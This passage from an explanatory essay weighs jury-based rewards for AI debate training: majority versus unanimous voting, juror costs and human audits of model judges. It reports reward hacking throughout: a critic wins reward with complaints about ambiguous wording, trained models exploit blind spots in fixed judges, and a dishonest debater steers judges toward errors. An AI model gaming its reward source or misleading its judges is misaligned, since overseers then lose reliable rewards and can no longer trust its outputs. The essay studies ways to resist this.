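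A majority vote would have reduced the reward for tricks that win a minority of votes and raised it for tricks that win a majority. Late in training, the critic often complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. These complaints sometimes won it a fraction of the reward but rarely a majority of votes. A trick that wins a quarter of the votes earns 0.25 on average when the reward is the share of votes, but only about 0.05 when a majority of nine independent jurors decides the whole reward. For a trick that wins three quarters of the votes, the figures are 0.75 and 0.95.

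In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find that source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something in the process prevents it. A jury of nine unchanging models is a fixed source. A rotating jury of people is partly fixed too, because the misconceptions common in the population stay the same when the jurors change.

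In the extreme case, a model trains on its own verdicts and so shares all its judge's blind spots. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training relies on the false assumption that a model's verdict on an answer it sees tracks whether the answer is correct.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses the same problem, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal didn't train any debaters. They tested whether verdicts would be accurate as rewards, with a single judge model in each of five debater-judge pairings. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The researchers consider endorsing a wrong answer a more important error than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

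If so, a majority may be the wrong threshold for a training jury. Suppose three independent jurors each endorse 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. By majority, they endorse 89.6% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones. If all three must agree, they endorse 51.2% of right answers and 0.8% of wrong ones. Requiring unanimity would also help with a shared blind spot. If each juror independently has a 65% chance of endorsing a particular wrong answer, it passes a majority vote 72% of the time but a unanimous one only 27%. However, nearly half of the right answers in the first example would earn nothing under unanimity. The rule also needs one side to lose by default when jurors disagree, so it suits a debate about one proposed solution better than a choice between two answers.

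### What several verdicts cost

Prasad and Nguyen wanted human experts to judge their 60 debates but found that getting several independent human verdicts on each would take too many resources. Training needs far more verdicts. Carro and colleagues showed their participants debates of up to 600 words. If a juror needs five minutes to read and judge one, and earns $35 an hour, each verdict costs about $2.90. Verdicts for a hypothetical training run of 100,000 debates would cost about $290,000 with one juror per debate and $2.6 million with nine.

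An overseer could use fewer jurors by asking them one at a time and stopping when five agree, which gives the same verdict as having all nine vote. With independent jurors who are right 80% of the time, this would take 6.2 jurors on average, nearly a third fewer. But each decision would take longer, and Elasky and colleagues note that collecting human labels already delays training. The debater may also have changed by the time the labels arrive.

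The same money could instead buy one verdict on each of nine times as many debates. If jurors' mistakes are random, they partly cancel out over a large training set even with one juror per debate, so the extra debates may be more useful than the extra jurors. A jury is better when individual rewards must be reliable, or when a majority rule would stop a common trick from working. AISI similarly asks whether giving people more time for each judgment is worth having less training data.

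Better protocols could reduce how much each juror has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount of oversight a debate needs as the smallest number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. If jurors had to check only one short claim, nine of them might spend less time in total than one person reading a long transcript. But the outcome would then depend entirely on that claim, and a dishonest debater would try to make it one that people get wrong.

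For long tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider fast human verdicts "hopelessly impractical", because a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). They would have a model judge every debate while people set the rules and audit the results. Human juries are much more affordable for audits. At the rate above, nine verdicts on each of 1,000 short debates would cost about $26,000 and show where the model judge's verdicts differ from most people's. Such an audit would miss mistakes that the model and most people share. To find some of those, the overseer could give a few of the debates to specialists with more time, including debates on which the jury was unanimous.
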